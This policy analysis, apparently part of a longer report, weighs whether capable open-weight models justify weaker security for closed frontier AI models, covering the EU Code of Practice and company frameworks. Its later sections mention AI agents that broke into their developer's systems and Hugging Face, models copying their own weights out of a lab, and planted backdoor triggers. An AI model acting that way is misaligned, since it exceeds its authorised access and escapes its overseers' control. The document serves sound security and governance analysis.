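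Anthropic publishes no weights, so the charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to it. But Amodei himself mentions another suspicion, that Anthropic's warnings protect its business. His opposition to a ban is some evidence against this, because a ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors from the American market. However, tighter limits on chips and distillation would also hold those competitors back.

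The programmer antirez replied that open weights are the mildest of AI's risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, while staff are testing a new model or misjudging its power, as in the Hugging Face incident. If he is right, laboratories need stronger internal controls regardless of what they release openly. Containing a model and preventing its theft are different tasks, but restricted networks and limits on outbound traffic help with both.

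Brockman's post came on 17 August, about three weeks after OpenAI signed the letter. He wrote that earlier in the year OpenAI had begun releasing its hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders, and that other companies had since published models "only a few months behind the frontier". He expected the next such model, due at the end of August, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He didn't name it, but linked to GLM-5.3.

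He advised organisations to use AI to find and fix their own flaws before attackers had similar tools, and to arrange access to restricted models before an emergency. When he tried the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol on his personal website, it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes, though he thought many were probably not exploitable on their own. He did not ask anyone to stop publishing weights.

OpenAI similarly wrote in its cybersecurity action plan that hacking-capable AI will "almost certainly" become available worldwide, and that the question is whether democratic societies can turn a temporary lead into lasting defences. This is a coherent case for guarding weights while supporting open models. It implies that security gains defenders a few months, and that its value depends on how they use them.

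### A framework from a developer that publishes its best models

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, proposed a voluntary framework for deciding which weights to release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers only open-weight models whose risky abilities approach or match those of the leading models.

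They ask developers to weigh where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A release becomes unacceptable when the first three create more risk than society can withstand, so a model that is too dangerous to release one year could be acceptable the next. They would also set the danger threshold lower for open weights than for a closed service, because a release reaches every kind of user at once. A skilled team could remove the safeguards and share the modified model with people who couldn't have removed them themselves.

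Developers would test the worst version that somebody could make by fine-tuning the model, and would give auditors full access to the weights. The results would put the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for modified copies | Full release |
| Yellow | Tolerable with extra measures | Staged or restricted release, such as access for vetted researchers |
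| Red | Unacceptable | The developer suspends release |

Tse and colleagues give the marginal-risk test a smaller role than it had for gpt-oss, using it to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. A model stronger than the closed frontier would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuing monitoring. One at the same level would get standard tests, and one well below it would get lighter treatment. They acknowledge that small increases in risk can compound over several releases, and ask developers to review periodically whether the threshold should change.

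This deals with part of the rising-baseline problem, because the red zone doesn't depend on what others have published, but the amount of scrutiny still does. If closed models improve suddenly, an open-weight model drops into a category with less scrutiny without becoming less dangerous. GLM-5.3 was about level with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench but well behind Mythos 5, so it could have fallen into either the middle or the lowest category, depending on which closed models counted. Tse and colleagues give no figure for "well below".

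They also expect the greatest danger to come from well-resourced attackers, because the largest models need a lot of computing power. That barrier may be lower than they suggest, since Mint reports that Muse Spark Open runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers.

Z.ai has an interest in the result, and the framework presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Still, the rules would constrain Z.ai more than the American companies, because Z.ai publishes its flagship models. OpenAI or Google could accept the rules and continue to publish only weaker models.

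The framework also gives developers of open-weight models a reason to pay for security. Suspending a release protects the public only as long as nobody steals the weights.

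## Do capable open models justify weaker security for closed ones?

Capable open-weight models justify weaker protection for a closed model they have overtaken, but seldom for a whole laboratory, because by the time an open-weight model catches up, the laboratory usually has a better one on its servers. The European Union's code for AI developers and some companies' own policies already allow weaker security when similar models are public, but they differ on whether this could also apply to the laboratory's newer model.

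### The exemption in the EU's code

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is one way to meet them. The European Commission could start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's drafters assumed that its safety and security chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

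Commitment 6 of that chapter covers theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Each company must name the attackers it intends to keep out, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders, and choose security measures to match. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop roughly these attackers. The company can phase in protection as a model becomes more capable, and must maintain it until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

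The Code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download, so an open release can end the duty to guard a closed model's weights. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and on 4 November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher on the Progress Index. If that index were the test, the duty to protect Fable 5 would have ended that day, about five months after its release. Fable 5.1 would still have needed protection, because Kimi K3.1 Pro only matched its score.

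The exemption makes sense where it applies, since a thief gains little from a model worse than a free one. But the clause doesn't specify which tests determine whether a model is inferior. Open models' measured lag is about four months longer on private benchmarks than on public ones, so the choice of test could shift the end of the security duty by about four months. A closed model might also score lower than an open one on average but be better at building exploits. Signatories are supposed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to limit serious risks, so such a model probably shouldn't qualify for the exemption.

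Models in training are a harder case because even the most ambitious new model is worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro early in training, so a literal reading would exempt it. It would lose the exemption on a day nobody can predict exactly, and an intruder who had entered the training system before then could wait there for the model to improve.

### What companies have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. If OpenAI can confirm that another developer has released a model at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area. Elsewhere in the document, "safeguards" includes security controls, so this clause probably covers the protection of weights. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when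 OpenAI published it.

The clause has three conditions. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the other developer's. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it does little when the other model is open-weight, because anyone can download the weights and even a password would be stronger protection. The clause therefore limits OpenAI mainly through the first condition, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

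OpenAI's threshold for biology is steadier. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. New open-weight models don't change that baseline, so they can't move a model out of High, though they could still lead OpenAI to protect it less.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a looser rule. It recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, but Google may accept less if its protections "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" with similar capabilities. Taken literally, this would let Google accept any level of protection for a Gemini model that is about as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, because GLM-5.3's weights have no protection. Google still has to judge that the security is adequate, and it gives this comparison only as an example of how it might do so.

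In practice, the same version of Google's framework raised the standard by introducing "Security Level 2+", which asks for more protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Meta has moved away from this kind of comparison. Its earlier *Frontier AI Framework* based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Once an open-weight model could enable that scenario, no later model would do so uniquely, so one careless developer's release could have kept Meta's own models below the threshold. The test in the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in April 2026, is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to the scenario, which more than one model can do.

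However, Meta still defines its thresholds by how much uplift a model provides, which depends on the baseline. If the baseline is what people can do with the best open-weight models, those models could lower Meta's estimate of how dangerous its own model is.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is less specific. It separates the company's own commitments from its hopes for the industry, so Anthropic has less need for a clause like OpenAI's. If rivals guard similar models poorly, Anthropic can skip the stricter industry-wide measures without breaking a commitment.

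### What high security costs

RAND's security levels include the cost of an attack but not the cost of defending against it. Defence is harder to price because much of the burden is time and lost research. Estimates of how long it would take to reach SL5 range from three to five years.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists some fairly ordinary protections: encryption of unreleased weights in storage and in transit, detailed logs, and a requirement that more than one person approve access. These slow employees down a little each time they need the weights. Isolated networks and hardware that limits outbound traffic cost more, since a laboratory has to design its data centres around them.

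OpenAI's experience in August 2026 gives some idea of how tighter security affects research. After finding that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, it added isolated testing environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

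On 18 August, that work and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold (Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). The company had also paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, told reporters that people could not proceed with their workloads until training runs met the requirements (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

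OpenAI's new monitoring also adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If monitoring added 20% to the computing needed for all research, a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could use only 83% of its computing for the research itself. If research slowed in proportion, the laboratory would lose two months of progress a year, and a four-month lead over a rival that did no monitoring would disappear in two years. This is an upper estimate, because not all work needs monitoring and research also depends on people and ideas.

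Much of this is a poor measure of the cost of protecting weights from theft. The monitoring covers the behavior of OpenAI's own models, and the company tightened its rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Isolated environments and restricted networks help against both theft and misbehaving models, so OpenAI would still have to pay for them even if it stopped worrying about theft. Relaxing weight security alone would therefore save less than the August figures suggest.

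Late preparation also contributed to the pauses. OpenAI had a model that needed stricter controls before all of its systems had them, so researchers had to wait. A laboratory that relaxed its security could face the same delay with its next model.

### Is a few months' delay worth buying?

The main argument for relaxing security is that even perfect security only delays others' access to a model's capabilities, because an open-weight model will match a laboratory's best current one in roughly four to nine months. In the meantime, the laboratory spends money on guards and hardware and its research slows down, while competitors that publish their weights avoid these burdens.

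One laboratory's security also does much less good if others with similar models are careless. Google acknowledges in its framework that the social value of some protections is much lower unless the whole industry adopts them. Suppose that three laboratories have equally capable models, and each model has an independent 10% chance of being stolen each year. The chance that at least one is stolen is about 27%. If one laboratory cuts its own risk tenfold, to 1%, that chance falls only to about 20%, which is still a meaningful reduction.

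In a Lawfare commentary, Uren called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors unwinnable. He was responding to a June 2026 warning that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks, issued by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Uren argues that ordinary hacking no longer needs the newest models, and that a provider can't tell a criminal from a legitimate tester without knowing the user's intent. He wants governments to spend less effort on mandatory guardrails and export bans, and more on fixing weak systems.

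Uren's argument is stronger against guardrails than against protecting weights. The hacker he describes got help from closed models by claiming to have permission, which no protection of the weights could have prevented. Uren doesn't recommend that laboratories relax their security. Even if he is right that everyone will have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk, it could still be harmful for a hostile state to have one much earlier.

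The same newsletter contains a good argument for temporary protection, although Uren doesn't apply it to AI models. It describes Operation Endgame, an international police effort against the networks that criminals use to spread malware. One network, Bumblebee, reappeared five months after police disrupted it, and another returned within three. Uren doesn't consider these operations failures, because criminals lost time and money rebuilding and came to distrust one another. He compares the work to mowing a lawn. Protecting each new model until an open-weight one matches it is similarly repetitive, and the delays are about as long.

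The value of a delay depends on whether defenders use it. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before the same abilities spread without safeguards. In the months before GLM-5.3, software makers used Mythos Preview to look for flaws. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window" and asks governments to help fix older problems, such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance. It also asks them to require AI developers to secure their own systems, so it treats stronger defences and guarded models as complementary.

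A theft would shorten this time without defenders knowing. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, every company could see that attackers had it and could hurry to install updates. If a spy agency had secretly copied Mythos Preview in April, software makers would have kept working as if attackers did not yet have it. A secret theft gives the ability to fewer attackers than an open release does, but their victims are less prepared.

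The answer might be different for biology. The models in the 2025 laboratory trial gave novices little measurable help, so protecting similar models for a few months would have prevented little harm. Protecting a future model that did help would be more valuable, but only if governments used the extra time to improve DNA screening or stockpile medicines, which can take much longer than a software update.

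### Jumps and long projects

A new closed model can be much better than the open ones even if open models catch up quickly. In April, Mythos Preview was far better at hacking than earlier models. GLM-5.3 repeated part of that jump within five months, so relying on open-weight models to stay behind would have been a mistake too. But on 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI believed that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

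A laboratory that had relaxed its security in July because the gap was narrowing would have needed to reverse the decision by August. It could restore some measures in days, such as requiring two people to approve access. Others, such as isolated data centres, custom hardware and trusted staff, take years. A laboratory deciding whether to start a two-year project has to rely on what it expects its own models to be able to do when the project ends, and nobody can know how capable open-weight models will be by then.

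Google applies security measures before its models reach dangerous thresholds, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Its framework reserves its highest protection, Security Level 4, for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI (iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*). A laboratory that began building that protection only after creating such a model would have to leave the model exposed or stop using it.

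The strongest reply is that a laboratory could spend heavily on protection for a jump in capability that never comes. That risk is a good reason to start with designs and small trials, which cost less than rebuilding every data centre. It is a weaker reason to remove existing protections, because most of the money for them has already been spent.

### Secrets, tampering and models that copy themselves

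Open-weight models reduce the value of a stolen copy of a closed model, but the network controls and staff checks that protect the closed model's weights also protect unpublished training methods. A rival could use those methods to improve several later models, even if an open model had already overtaken the one it stole. This argument applies only to methods that other developers haven't worked out or published, and R1 showed how quickly they can do so.

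Tampering is a bigger concern for models with many customers. Someone who can change a model's weights might plant a trigger that makes it leak data or write insecure code. Businesses would still be using that model after a better open-weight one came out, so the harm to them wouldn't shrink. Google puts preventing theft and unauthorised changes in one category of security, and notes that it helps against both misuse and models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

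The EU's exemption doesn't distinguish between copying a model and changing it. It frees the developer of an exempt model from the Code's duty to prevent both unauthorised access and theft, although other laws may still require the developer to protect customers. A better rule would let developers relax the limits on copying a closed model that open ones match, while still requiring controls on changing it.

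Models might also try to copy their own weights out of a laboratory (self-exfiltration). The Code requires a company to file a first report within five days of learning that one of its models was involved in a serious breach of this kind. The exemption doesn't cover this requirement, so a developer would still have to report a model's escape even if Commitment 6 no longer required it to contain that model.

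An escaped model can do harm even if a better one is free to download, because some of the harm comes from how it escapes. In July, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the company's own research systems, as well as Hugging Face's, without trying to take any weights. A model no better than GLM-5.3 could do similar damage from inside a laboratory, where it may start with access that an outsider would need months to get. How much containment a model needs therefore depends mostly on what it can do in its surroundings, not on whether an equally good open-weight model exists.

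### A matched model and its successor

By mid-June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had been on sale for four months, and GLM-5.2 had just matched it at short hacking tasks. A thief therefore had almost no reason to steal Opus 4.6 for that work.

Anthropic also had Opus 4.6's successor, Mythos Preview, which was far better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits. If Anthropic finished training Mythos Preview in mid-February, as the SemiAnalysis researchers assumed, it had been on Anthropic's servers for about four months before an open-weight model matched Opus 4.6.

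This will usually happen to a laboratory that keeps improving its models. Suppose it releases a better model every *I* months, holds each one for *H* months after training, and sees open-weight models match it after *L* months. The successor finishes training I − H months after the current model's release. It already exists when the open-weight model catches up if

I − H < L

With a lag of four months and a holding time of 114 days (3.75 months), this is true for any laboratory that releases a better model at least every seven and a half months. If the laboratory holds models for only one month, it has to release a better model more often than every five months.

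The table shows what each rule might have allowed if Anthropic had adopted it, looking only at hacking ability.

| Rule | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Full protection, because GLM-5.2 was about equal at best | Full protection |
| OpenAI's clause | Possibly weaker protection, if the three conditions were met | Possibly weaker too, because the change applies to a whole area such as hacking |
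| Google's clause | Almost any level, on a literal reading | No reduction, because no open-weight model was similar |
| Meta's earlier test | Probably below the threshold, because GLM-5.2 offered the same help | Possibly above it |
| Meta's current test | Depends on how much it would contribute to an attack | More likely to be above the threshold |

OpenAI's clause seems riskiest because it adjusts the requirements for a whole area rather than for a single model. A requirement lowered because of GLM-5.2 might also have applied to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's first condition should prevent this, since the theft of Mythos Preview would have increased the overall risk, but only if the people judging the change considered the unreleased model.

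Anthropic could reasonably have saved some money on Opus 4.6 by relaxing its security. It might have run the model in more data centres, let more engineers work directly with the weights, or removed limits on outbound traffic from the model's servers. None of this would have been safe if those servers shared a network or passwords with the ones holding Mythos Preview, because an intruder could have moved from one to the other. Keeping the two apart also costs money, which might use up much of the saving. The controls against tampering would still have been worth keeping while customers used Opus 4.6.

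If Anthropic had relaxed its security for both models, a thief could have had Mythos Preview for about two and a half months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Mythos 5 would have been worth more, because it was still well ahead of GLM-5.3 at building exploits in August. A thief only has to copy each model once, so even a few weeks of weaker security could have given away that whole advantage. Anthropic's savings over those weeks would have been small by comparison.

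Capable open models can justify weaker protection against theft when a developer has no better model in development. Suppose a company's best model trails Kimi K3.1 Pro at everything, and the company makes its money by adapting that model for hospitals or banks. Thieves would gain little general ability from its weights, so SL4 protection against theft would be a waste. The company would still need to protect its customers' data and prevent tampering. If it later decided to train a model that could overtake the open-weight ones, it would need stronger protection in place before training began.
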